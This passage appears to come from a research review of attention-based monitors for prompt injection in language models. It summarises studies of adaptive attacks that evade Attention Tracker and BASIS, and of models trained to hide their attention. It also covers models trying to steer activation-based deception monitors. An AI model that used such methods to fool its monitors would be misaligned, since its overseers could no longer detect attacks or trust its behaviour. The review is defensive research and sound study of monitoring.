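Written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. In 47.0 per cent of the 634 turns where the probe correctly flagged an attack, the model recognised the risk but did nothing about it. In another 30.9 per cent, the model never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. In the remaining 22.1 per cent, it recognised the attack and avoided acting on it. When the model responded this way, the attack failed 92.9 per cent of the time, but this response appeared in fewer than half of the cases where the attack failed.

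The exposure signal can still be useful. When the probe flagged an attack, Dong and colleagues inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning, saying that it had seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent without reducing the model's performance on clean tasks. In one of the remaining failures, the model worked out the right restaurant for the user, then sent an email the user had not asked for.

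Dong and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the attack eventually succeeded. The AUROC was between 0.825 and 0.891, depending on the test set, compared with 0.959 to 0.976 for exposure. Qin and colleagues' higher figure of 0.953 is not good evidence that attention predicts override better than hidden states do, because they had to predict only the next answer, while an agent may take several more turns before it acts on an attack.

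### Role confusion as a rival account

Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds, and largely ignore the markers that show where it came from. If a sentence on a web page sounds like the user, the model gives it the user's authority. On this account, the model still keeps track of its instructions but mistakes the attacker's text for one of them. This differs from the usual explanation behind attention-based detectors, in which the planted instruction competes with the operator's, and the model follows the planted one when it draws enough attention.

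Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for different roles, such as user, tool and the model's own reasoning, and trained probes to identify the role from the model's internal vectors. Because the text was the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked real user messages as tool output. In four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from a user, and at most 20 per cent that it came from a tool.

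The same measure predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the probe's score for the command's resemblance to user text was lowest, and 70 per cent in the group where it was highest. In another 626 attempts, the attacker planted fake reasoning, some in the model's own style and some reworded to remove that style. The success rate rose from 9 to 90 per cent as the probe's score for resemblance to the model's own reasoning increased.

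The rewording kept the argument the same, so it also tests whether style causes attacks to succeed. It cut the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent. A less convincing argument doesn't seem to explain the drop, because absurd arguments in the right style worked almost as well as plausible ones (60 against 63 per cent). This is strong evidence that style matters, but weaker evidence that it works through the role representation, because the experiment changed the text and didn't change the representation directly.

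In Gupta and Tembey's comparison, the role probe was less closely related to attack success than attention was. This isn't a fair test of the two accounts, though, because Ye and colleagues' probe for agents measures resemblance to user text, while Gupta and Tembey's measures resemblance to a system prompt. Gupta and Tembey also describe their version as exploratory.

The two accounts may also describe different stages of the same process. *ChatInject* (2025) found that formatting a planted instruction to imitate a chat's role markers moved attention at the last token from the user's instruction towards the attacker's. A model might first mistake the source of the text and then attend to it as it would to any other instruction, so that the confusion causes the shift in attention. Researchers could test this by changing the role representation while leaving the text alone, and checking whether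 attention and obedience both change. They could also hold attention fixed during the same intervention. If the model still changed which instruction it obeyed, role confusion would be able to affect behaviour in a way that an attention monitor cannot detect.

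## Could it work as a live warning?

Besides ranking inputs well, a live monitor needs a threshold that works on inputs it hasn't been tested on. It has to raise few enough false alarms that operators keep acting on its warnings, and it has to give those warnings early enough to prevent the damage. It also has to extract the attention weights from software built for speed.

### A perfect ranking with a bad threshold

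Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran the released version of Attention Tracker on two benchmarks. On both, its AUROC was 1.00 and it raised no false alarms. It caught every attack in Open-Prompt-Injection but missed 69 per cent of those in MMLU-PI, a new benchmark built from multiple-choice exam questions. These attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

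The results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Here is a made-up example with three clean inputs and three attacks:

| Input | Focus score | Alarm below 0.40 | Alarm below 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.85 | No | No |
| Clean | 0.78 | No | No |
| Clean | 0.70 | No | No |
| Attack | 0.55 | No (missed) | Yes |
| Attack | 0.48 | No (missed) | Yes |
| Attack | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

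Every attack scores below every clean input, so the AUROC is 1.0. With a threshold of 0.40, the detector still misses two of the three attacks. A threshold of 0.62 would catch all three, but an operator who chose 0.40 based on earlier data, where attacks scored lower, might not learn this until some attacks had succeeded. Hung and colleagues reported only AUROCs for Attention Tracker and left the user to choose the threshold.

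Operators usually have plenty of ordinary traffic, so they could use that alone to set the threshold just below nearly all the clean scores. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for several detectors, using 100 harmless requests and aiming for at most 1 per cent false alarms. In ten tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Attention Tracker then missed at most 5.3 per cent of attacks. On two Qwen2.5 models, it missed up to 27.0 and 23.7 per cent. Recalibrating on clean traffic therefore helps more on some models than on others.

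The false-alarm rate met its 1 per cent target on only one of the three models, at 0.7 per cent, and was 2.4 and 3.1 per cent on the other two. This isn't surprising, because 1 per cent of 100 requests is a single request, so one unusual score can move the threshold a long way.

The tests of AlignSentinel suggest that one threshold may not suit both users' messages and tool outputs. When the conflicting instruction came from the user, Attention Tracker missed 49 to 95 per cent of attacks, depending on the field, and raised false alarms on at most 2 per cent of other inputs. When it came from a tool's output, Attention Tracker missed 1 to 49 per cent of attacks but raised false alarms on up to 15 per cent of other inputs. Jia, Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to a threshold that generalises poorly. They report only error rates, so the detector's scores may also have separated attacks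 poorly from other inputs.

All this weakens the claim that instruction attention predicts anything on new inputs. A ranking that holds up on new data is useful evidence, but a monitor must produce a decision for each request as it arrives.

### When overrides are rare

Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 overrides. A detector catches 95 per cent of the overrides and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the other requests. It will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

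Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector achieves that. MMLU-PI has 200 clean inputs. A detector that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval), or roughly 1,500 false alarms in this example. To establish a rate below 0.1 per cent, researchers would need about 3,000 clean inputs with no false alarms, and those inputs would have to resemble the operator's real traffic.

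False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because a monitor may check them at every step. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless 50-step task has a 39 per cent chance of at least one.

A detector that checks whether an injection is present would also flag attacks that the model resists. Probes trained on outcomes, like the one in BASIS, reduce this problem but do not remove it.

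### What to do with an alarm

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after each alarm. Blocking every flagged request in the example would stop 95 overrides and refuse 999 legitimate requests. Jia, Shao and colleagues point out that false alarms frustrate users, create unnecessary investigations and can eventually lead operators to abandon a detector.

The simplest response to an alarm is to log it. Logging doesn't stop the model from ignoring an instruction, but a sudden rise in alarms after a change to the system prompt would be worth investigating even if most individual alarms were false.

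An operator could also repeat the instructions and have the model answer again. A false alarm then takes some extra time and computation, and the user may never notice. Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that a reminder in the model's reasoning can work well against attacks. For gradual drift, *Drift No More?* (2025) tested reminders at the fourth and seventh turns. In its experiments, drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and in its model of drift, reminders can shift that level.

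Escalation passes the flagged case to a person or a slower, more accurate model. Suppose a second check takes 8.2 seconds, keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones. Running it on all 100,000 requests would take about 228 hours of computing time. Running it only on the 1,094 flagged requests would take two and a half hours and leave 90 real alarms and 50 false ones. Escalation is probably the most promising use of instruction attention, because a first filter that needs little computing can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. But the second check may be less accurate on flagged requests than this calculation assumes, since it may well misclassify the same requests as the first.

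*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that combines several of these responses. It scores how similar in meaning an agent's next action is to its goal, and it is most sensitive to destructive actions and least sensitive to actions that only gather information. A second model confirms high-risk cases, and a moving average over recent scores keeps a single exploratory step from triggering an intervention. When the system intervenes, it adds a correction to the tool's output before the agent reads it. An attention monitor could use the same scheme with attention scores in place of similarity scores.

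### When to take the reading

Attention Tracker measures attention only once, before the model writes anything, so it cannot detect the model breaking a rule 800 words into its response. A monitor would have to keep measuring attention as the model writes to catch that.

Attention can be measured continuously while a model writes. Marwah and colleagues compute attention to the prompt at every token, using the last layer, although they tested their index mainly on repetition. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* stores attention to images throughout reasoning of more than 2,000 tokens. To save memory, it favours layers 11 to 20 and keeps the weights at half precision. Neither provides a tested alarm for broken instructions. Such an alarm would presumably need a threshold that changes with position, because attention to the instructions tends to fall as the text grows,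 even when the model complies. If the software shows users each word as the model writes it, the alarm may come after they have read the sentence that breaks the instructions.

Agents offer a better opportunity for a live warning, because a planned email or payment does no harm until the software carries it out. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies checks made before the software acts, which it calls pre-action review. The monitor can then use everything the model has written, including the exact action planned.

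Attention Tracker, the existing attention detector, does badly on agents. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) were the first to evaluate it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools and attackers plant instructions in the tools' output. For most model families, its results were close to chance. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to long, structured tool outputs, which break the detector's assumptions about where attention normally goes.

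A simplified head shows how this could happen. Suppose the exponentials of its scores add up to 50 for the operator's instruction and 50 for a planted one, and each ordinary data token adds 1:

| Data tokens | Instruction attention, clean | Instruction attention, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.50 | 50 ÷ 150 = 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 50 ÷ 5,050 = 0.0099 | 50 ÷ 5,100 = 0.0098 |

The attack causes a large drop in attention when the text is short, but attention to a long text is low with or without the attack, and small differences between tool outputs would hide the attack's effect. Hung and colleagues found that longer data had little effect on their selected heads, but they tested this with one instruction on Llama 3, not with an agent's tool outputs.

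Kawasaki and Lee had more success with linear classifiers that use attention from many heads, as long as the training data came from the setting where the detector would run. So attention carries some information about attacks on agents. But an operator would have to collect labelled attacks on their own agent, and might have to do so again after adding a tool that returns a different kind of output.

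### Getting the weights out of a running model

Most companies run language models with FlashAttention, a fast method that computes attention weights in small blocks and discards them as it goes. Storing all the weights for one layer with 32 heads takes about a gigabyte of memory for 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000, according to *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026).

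They also show that a monitor doesn't need to store the weights. FlashAttention already keeps a running total of the exponentials for each head, and it can keep a second total for the instruction tokens alone. In the earlier "Be brief" example, the exponentials were 6, 1, 2 and 1. After a first block containing the marker and "Be", the two totals are 7 and 1. After a second block containing "brief" and "Why", they are 10 and 3. Dividing 3 by 10 gives the instruction attention of 0.30, and the individual weights are no longer needed. (The real software also rescales both totals along the way to avoid very large numbers.)

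Volodichev and colleagues computed the statistics behind five published detectors this way in every head and layer of Qwen3-8B, which added 16 per cent to the running time with 2,000 tokens and 1.4 per cent with 35,000. Instruction attention alone should add less, because it is among the quickest of these statistics to compute. However, they measured a single pass over a finished answer, and the added time could be different while a model is still generating one.

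In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) did measure how much exporting attention weights slows generation. Their modified FlashAttention made each token of Llama 3.1 8B's output take 4.9 per cent longer, compared with 22.7 per cent when they recomputed the weights separately. But it exports only weights above a chosen threshold, which suits monitors that look for a few prominent tokens better than those that measure total attention to instructions. If each of 100 instruction tokens gets a weight of 0.004, their total is 0.40, yet a cutoff of 0.01 would drop all of them. Blum and colleagues say the software could be extended to export weights at chosen positions without structural changes.

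Ordinary attention software, which returns the weights, may be fast enough for small jobs. In *VisConf* (2026), using it instead of FlashAttention-2 barely changed a 3-billion-parameter model's running time when the model generated 8 or 16 candidate answers per question. With 32 candidates, the model took 18 per cent longer.

Wang and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds per request for Attention Tracker, although Hung and colleagues describe its focus score as coming "for free". Wang and colleagues' own method, which reads hidden states from the same model, took 0.11 seconds. Both methods need to process the prompt only once, so much of the difference probably comes from the software implementation.

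Newer model designs also make attention weights harder to interpret. *Attention Drift* (2026) notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head a learned option to attend to nothing. In the four-token example, if this option had an exponential of 10, the total would rise from 10 to 20 and instruction attention would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. The balance between the tokens would stay the same, so a ratio of instruction to data, such as the attention competition ratio, would not change. Qwen3-Next instead gates each head's output, so the weights may look normal even when the head contributes almost nothing.

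Some models use full attention in only a fraction of their layers, such as one in four in the Qwen3.6 model that Gupta and Tembey studied. Linear attention, a common substitute, compresses earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size and doesn't produce a softmax weight for each token. A monitor can still read the weights in the full-attention layers, but it will miss anything the model takes from its instructions through the other layers.

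Outsiders cannot read the attention weights of closed models. Hung and colleagues suggest that developers could publish summary figures such as the focus score. Alternatively, an operator could give the prompt and the finished answer to a small open model and measure attention there. Volodichev and colleagues used such proxies to detect answers that the supplied documents did not support. On two of three benchmarks, a proxy with 4 billion parameters beat the best of nine language models acting as judges. Using attention alongside the proxy's other internal signals significantly improved its F1 score in 6 of 12 comparisons and never significantly lowered it.

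The proxy's attention could help an operator judge whether an answer complies, but it shows how the proxy processes the answer, not what the closed model attended to while writing it.

### Other ways to monitor a model

Companies already monitor the internals of models in live use, but the examples that Blum and colleagues give are probes that read activations (the model's internal vectors), not instruction attention. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse. Anthropic has tested a series of increasingly sophisticated probes on live traffic, using the ones that need more compute only for suspicious requests. Companies may also use monitors that they have not described.

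Wang and colleagues compared their own activation method, PVDetector, with Attention Tracker and several text classifiers. They built an assistant that was supposed to discuss only recipes, then used prompt injections to try to make it answer unrelated questions. PVDetector starts from 30 pairs of requests, one forbidden and one allowed in each pair. It subtracts the average activations for the allowed requests from those for the forbidden ones, and then measures how far a new request points in the resulting direction. These are the ranges over three models and ten combinations of attack and question set, with Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 as an example of a text classifier:

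| Monitor | What it reads | False alarms | Attacks missed | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVDetector | Activations | 0.3–2.7% | 0–0.3% | 0.11 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention weights | 0.7–3.1% | 0–27% | 1.59 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Text | 0% | 0–98.7% | 0.05 |

PVDetector clearly did best, but the test favoured it. All the attacks were requests about something other than recipes, and PVDetector had learned from examples of exactly that distinction. When Wang and colleagues protected the recipe assistant with a direction learned from a travel assistant, the detector missed 26.7 per cent of one type of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. PVDetector also has to be recalibrated for each model, and it needs the same access to the model's internals as an attention monitor. Its results measure how well it detects attacks, not whether the model obeyed them.

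Text classifiers are fast and work with any model, including closed ones, but attacks often look harmless when read without the rules they break. Prompt-Guard-2 missed more than 90 per cent of attacks that falsely told the recipe assistant that its task was complete. In the tests by Jia, Shao and colleagues, its predecessor wrongly flagged 89 per cent of the clean inputs from Open-Prompt-Injection.

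For many instructions, checking the output is better than any of these. A short program can directly test whether an answer is in French or under 100 words. Reading attention makes sense only if it provides an earlier warning or covers rules that are hard to check. Even then, an operator should compare it with a second language model that reads the rule and the answer.

Monitors can also follow an agent's actions over time. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to eventually violate a safety rule, given its current state. It detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8 per cent. In the example of 100,000 requests, this would mean nearly 12,000 false alarms. That rate may be more tolerable for the agents in the study, because all of them eventually violated a rule when left unsupervised.

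### Using attention to choose what to check

When an agent is about to act, *AgentWatcher* uses attention only to pick out the parts of the context that seem to have led to the action. A second language model then decides whether those parts contain a planted instruction.

It measures attention from the words of the planned action to each token of the emails, web pages and other outside text. It averages this over all heads and layers, then finds the stretches of 10 tokens with the highest attention. It also keeps the 150 tokens before each stretch and the 50 after, because heavily attended tokens are often full stops or other delimiters that gather information from the surrounding text. The top three passages, 630 tokens at most, go to the second model along with the user's task, the planned action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection.

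On AgentDojo, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 22 per cent to at most 1 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73 to 71 per cent. The attention weights came from a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B rather than the agent's own model, so the method could also be used with closed models from Anthropic and Google, where it worked about as well. The weights only have to be accurate enough for the three passages to include the planted text.

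However, most of the protection comes from the second model. When the researchers removed the attention step and gave the second model the whole context, attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, and the agent completed 70 per cent of ordinary tasks. The attention step helped somewhat more with certain long documents. On a code-completion dataset, for example, it lowered the success rate of one type of attack from 10 to 3 per cent. It also shortens the text the second model has to read.

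Each check takes 8.2 seconds on average. The researchers recommend running it only before risky actions, such as executing shell commands or using passwords, and skipping routine ones such as reading files. Running it less often would also leave fewer chances for false alarms.

*AgentWatcher* still detects only whether an injection is present. Its rules require the second model to report a planted instruction even if it doesn't affect the agent's action. In one example, the planted text asks for a money transfer and the agent only looks up a date, but the second model still reports an injection. Since the second model sees the planned action, an operator could change the rules to stop the agent only when that action serves the attacker and log the other cases.

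## Can attention and obedience be pulled apart on purpose?

An attacker could try to break the link between attention and obedience by choosing the right words, and a developer could break it by training the model. The model might also learn to break it by controlling its own internal activity. If any of them can do this easily, attention may predict compliance well in ordinary tests but fail when the link has been broken on purpose.

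### Why the link can break

With its usual settings, Attention Tracker measures attention in only three of Llama 3's 1,024 heads, at a single token. To evade it, an attacker has to keep those three heads attending to the operator's instruction. The other 1,021 heads can still attend to the planted instruction, and other tokens can relay its content to the answer.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, even within a single head, many different sets of attention weights generally produce exactly the same output for long enough texts. Suppose a head reads three tokens with the values 0, 1 and 2, and the middle one is the instruction. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Attention to the instruction has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

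In a real head, the values are vectors, so new weights must reproduce every component of the output. A text of $n$ tokens has $n$ weights. If the value vectors have length $d_v$, keeping the output the same puts at most $d_v$ linear constraints on the weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. That leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such ways.

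Brunner and colleagues also split BERT's attention into a part that affects the head's output and a part that cancels out. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, nothing cancelled out. As texts grew longer, the part that affected the output correlated less with the raw attention weights.

However, Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-altered weights applies here too. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could produce it. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still describes the problem as real for relatively long inputs. Only experiments, not the proof, can show whether an attacker can find words that exploit this freedom.

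### Attackers who know the detector

Jia, Shao and colleagues tested Attention Tracker against an attacker who had a copy of the model, Qwen2-1.5B, and knew how the detector scores inputs. The attacker had to avoid the alarm and also make the model give the answer the attacker wanted. These are the shares of attacks that the detector missed:

| What the attacker could change | Open-Prompt-Injection (50 cases) | MMLU-PI (25 cases) |
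|---|---|---|
| Text leading into the planted instruction | 66% | 100% |
| That text and the instruction's wording | 96% | 100% |
| Both, and the data that came with the instruction | 96% | 100% |

Every attack that evaded the detector made the model give the attacker's answer while attention in the selected heads looked normal. This is strong evidence against the claim that attention still tracks compliance when someone deliberately tries to separate the two.

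Jia, Shao and colleagues suggest that rewording made the planted text look less like an instruction. If the selected heads respond mainly to text that looks like a command, a model can apparently obey text that does not activate them.

The test covers only one small model, and its samples are small, so the true miss rate, measured at 66 per cent, could be anywhere from about 52 to 78 per cent. Attention Tracker's threshold was already poor on MMLU-PI, and a better one might have caught some of the adaptive attacks.

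Qin and colleagues attacked their own detector, BASIS, on Qwen3-8B, using one task, sentiment classification, and one version of the operator's instructions. The attacker could see the scores of the probe it was trying to fool. One search method could add any text, even garbled text, while the other favoured fluent text.

| Probe the attacker tried to fool | Added text | Attacks the model obeyed | Of these, caught by BASIS | Share of all attacks that got through |
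|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary attacks) | Various | 50 of 500 | 94.0% | 0.6% |
| Override probe | Any | 45 of 50 | 73.3% | 24.0% |
| Override probe | Fluent | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Presence probe | Any | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0% |
| Presence probe | Fluent | 49 of 50 | 100% | 0% |

In the hardest test, BASIS still caught almost three quarters of the overrides. But the share of attacks that got through rose fortyfold, from 3 in 500 for ordinary attacks to 12 in 50, because the attacker had also made the model far more likely to obey. An operator who had tested BASIS only on ordinary attacks would have greatly underestimated how many would succeed.

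BASIS did much better than Attention Tracker, but the two studies don't show whether the override probe's training on outcomes was the reason. They used different models, tasks and thresholds, and we can't tell whether their attackers searched equally hard. BASIS also reads many more heads, which may make it harder to fool regardless of its training labels.

The only attack that got past BASIS was aimed at the probe trained on outcomes. Both attacks on the presence probe failed, although it was trained only to detect whether an attack was present. With 50 cases per test, a detector with a perfect result could still have a true miss rate of about 7 per cent. The study does show that a probe trained on outcomes can withstand some attackers who see its scores. Testing whether such probes are more robust in general would require running the same attacks, with the same amount of compute, against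 both kinds of detector on one model.

### Is attention to the attacker's text harder to hide?

*AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method that measures attention to the outside text instead of the instructions. After the model answers, the method ranks the passages in the context by how much attention they received from the answer's tokens. The researchers had an attacker add a passage designed to make Llama 3.1 8B give a false answer while drawing as little attention as possible. They measured attention in only one layer, which should have made the passage easier to hide.

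The attacks worked in 94 or 98 per cent of cases, depending on where the attacker could add text. In every successful attack, the planted passage still ranked first, and removing it cut the success rate to 2 per cent. When the attacker aimed only for low attention, the attack worked in 28 or 62 per cent of cases, and the method still found the passage in every successful attack. The attacker struggled to reduce average attention to the planted text below about three times the level typical of clean text.

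The contrast with Attention Tracker may arise because a model has to get information from a planted instruction to carry it out, but can keep reading the operator's instruction while disobeying it. The attacker could not find a way to get the planted instruction followed without drawing the model's attention to it. A monitor may therefore be harder to evade if it looks for attention going to untrusted text.

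The task was easier than live detection, though, because every input was known to contain a planted passage and *AttnTrace* only had to find it. It also takes 10 to 20 seconds. When the researchers split a planted instruction into four pieces and scattered them across the context, the five highest-ranked passages included between 77 and 87 per cent of the pieces. The researchers left out the user's instruction in that test because current models otherwise tended to resist the attack.

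### Training a model to hide its attention

A developer has more power than an outside attacker, because training can change how the model computes its attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that this was easy to do with the models of the time. They chose tasks where certain words were important for a correct answer, then penalised the model during training for attending to those words. In one task, the model had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, and the penalised words were those that revealed gender.

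These are the results for BERT, with attention averaged over heads:

| Task | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary → trained to hide | Attention to the words, ordinary → trained to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2 → 97.2% | 13.9 → under 0.001% |
| Gender of the person described | 72.8% | 100 → 99.9% | 80.8 → under 0.001% |
| Sentiment of a film review | 50.4% | 90.8 → 90.6% | 59.0 → under 0.001% |
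| Admission to graduate school | 68.2% | 74.7 → 75.2% | 2.6 → under 0.01% |

The models must still have been using the hidden words, because accuracy was lower when the researchers removed them. Checking every head separately would not have helped an auditor either. In another version, Pruthi and colleagues penalised whichever head attended most to the words. On the surgeon task, this cut the highest attention in any head from 99.7 to less than 0.001 per cent without reducing accuracy.

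The information reached the output in different ways in different models. In a recurrent network, the vectors for neighbouring words already contained it. The network still identified gender correctly more than 99 per cent of the time when its attention on gendered pronouns was set to zero after training. A simpler network could not mix words before the attention step, so it made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate for their small weights. On film reviews, however, the two smaller networks lost much of their accuracy when trained to give the words little attention.

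Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions with the most heavily attended words highlighted. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with manipulated attention, although the model relied on gender in both cases.

A developer could cause a similar problem in a language model without meaning to deceive anyone, by penalizing the model in training whenever an attention monitor raises an alarm. The training could reduce alarms by making the model more compliant, or by teaching it to attend to its instructions whether or not it follows them. The second might not be difficult, since attention heads already place large weights on attention sinks that contribute almost nothing.

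Published tests from 2025 or 2026 that train a language model against an attention monitor are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns monitors that read activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which McGuinness and colleagues fine-tuned a model to hide harmless concepts from such monitors. The model also evaded monitors it had not encountered in training. If attention works the same way, monitoring different attention heads after training might not restore the signal.

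A cautious developer would therefore keep the attention monitor out of training and use it only to check the finished model. In *HIPO*, training for compliance raised attention to system prompts as a side effect, which suggests that developers may lose little by leaving the monitor out of training.

### Can a model control what a monitor sees?

A model that could hide its internal activity during a conversation would be a problem even if nobody had trained it to. With neurofeedback, people can learn to control some of their brain activity by watching a live measurement of it. Baldelli and colleagues tried something similar with ten open-weight models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They computed a score from a model's activations, showed the model the score after each turn, and told it to raise or lower the score.

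When the models could write their own sentences, some moved the score a long way. Gemma-4-31B moved it by 24 points in 20 turns, on a scale where 100 points covers nearly the whole normal range. But another model of similar ability could move Gemma's score by about as much when it wrote the sentences. The models had probably learned which sentences get high scores, and they could do that without access to their own activations.

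Baldelli and colleagues therefore held the sentence constant, so that the model could affect the score only through how it processed the text. Seven of the ten models showed no control. The other three showed real but tiny effects, with scores differing by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 points between the two instructions.

They also tested eight of the models against monitors for deception and five other concepts, using sentences that the monitors would flag. On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score when told to. Qwen3.5-27B could raise it by about a point, but only when the researchers didn't tell it what the score measured. Letting the models reason first gave them no lasting control.

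This is mildly reassuring about current open models, but Baldelli and colleagues caution that more capable ones might do better. They also cite less reassuring work by Kowalski and colleagues (2026), who told models not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The models weakened the concept's trace in their activations so much that probes missed it in most trials.

These experiments do not test attention weights. The monitors use attention pooling, in which the probe averages over tokens without using the model's own attention. Since a model computes its attention weights from its activations, control over its activations might bring some control over its attention weights, but the experiments do not show whether it does.

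The study also found that the monitors' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, even when the feedback was random. This problem is similar to the effect of context length on attention.

### Secret or varied heads

An operator could keep the choice of heads secret or change it from one request to the next. In Llama 3, a looser cutoff leaves 22 heads, which together work about as well as the usual three. These heads can form 1,540 different sets of three, though Hung and colleagues did not test whether each set would work.

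Keeping the selected heads secret won't help much if an attacker can repeat the selection. The model and the toy task are public, so the attacker could find the same 22 heads and try to evade detection by all of them. Heads chosen using an operator's private data would be harder to guess. Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA, a classifier that weights every head by how well it separates clean inputs from attacked ones. In Qwen2-1.5B, the weights it learned from AgentDojo had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned from other datasets, where 1 would mean the same pattern.

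An operator also has limited freedom to change which heads the detector uses, because swapping in a head that worked elsewhere could make the detector worse. On AgentDojo, 42 per cent of heads gave the user's task a larger share of their attention during attacks, the opposite of the pattern Attention Tracker relies on. The sample was small, and the study did not test attackers who had to guess which heads the detector used.

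### Combined signals

Whether a second signal makes evasion harder depends on how the operator combines it with the first. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two detectors 30 per cent of the time, independently. If either detector can raise the alarm, the attacker has to fool both and succeeds only 9 per cent of the time. If both have to agree, as in BASIS, fooling one is enough, and the attacker succeeds 51 per cent of the time. Requiring agreement therefore reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier.

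Real attackers can also target both detectors at once. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that its adaptive attacks got past every detector it evaluated, even when it combined several.

*AttnTrace* can improve Attention Tracker in long documents by picking out the three passages that most influenced the answer. Attention Tracker then checks only those. For simple planted instructions, this cut the share of missed attacks from 64 to 21 per cent and the false alarm rate from 13 to 6 per cent. But these attacks were not designed to evade the combined method.

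A different kind of signal may help more. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether outside text caused an agent to call a tool. With 200 attempts per case, adaptive attackers succeeded 6.56 per cent of the time against a Gemini model and 9.84 per cent against a Llama model, while several other defences became much less effective. A system could run a causal test like this after an attention-based detector raises an alarm. *PIShield* (2025), which applies a classifier to activations, also reports a consistently low miss rate under adaptive attack.

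These encouraging results, like those for BASIS, all come from researchers testing their own defences. The most damaging results, in *The Attacker Moves Second* and in work by Jia, Shao and colleagues, come from researchers attacking other people's defences. The defences may differ in quality, but an outside team also has more reason to keep trying until an attack succeeds.

### Retraining on new attacks

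Retraining clearly helps when a detector is used in a new setting. On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.57 with heads chosen on the toy task and only 0.62 with heads chosen on AgentDojo. AttnDA reached 0.94 when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on AgentDojo, but between 0.62 and 0.65 when they trained it on other data. The 0.94 is uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo cases in total, and its 95 per cent interval is 0.84 to 1.00.

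Detectors that read attention may need retraining less often than those that read activations. When Kawasaki and Lee trained on one dataset and tested on another, AttnDA had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that read activations. But fitting a detector more closely to its training data can make it worse on other datasets. In a test on one Qwen model, Kawasaki and Lee trained two versions of AttnDA on AgentDojo. The version that also learned how attention heads vary together did slightly better on AgentDojo, but its AUROC on InjecAgent was 0.41, compared with 0.84 for the simpler version.

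Little data may be needed. On one task, Qin and colleagues' probes kept an AUROC above 0.95 with only 100 training examples. But the attacks in those examples were ordinary, and adaptive ones take much more computing to produce. Neither team retrained its detector on attacks that had evaded it and then let the attacker try again, so it is unclear whether retraining would stop a determined attacker or only slow them down.
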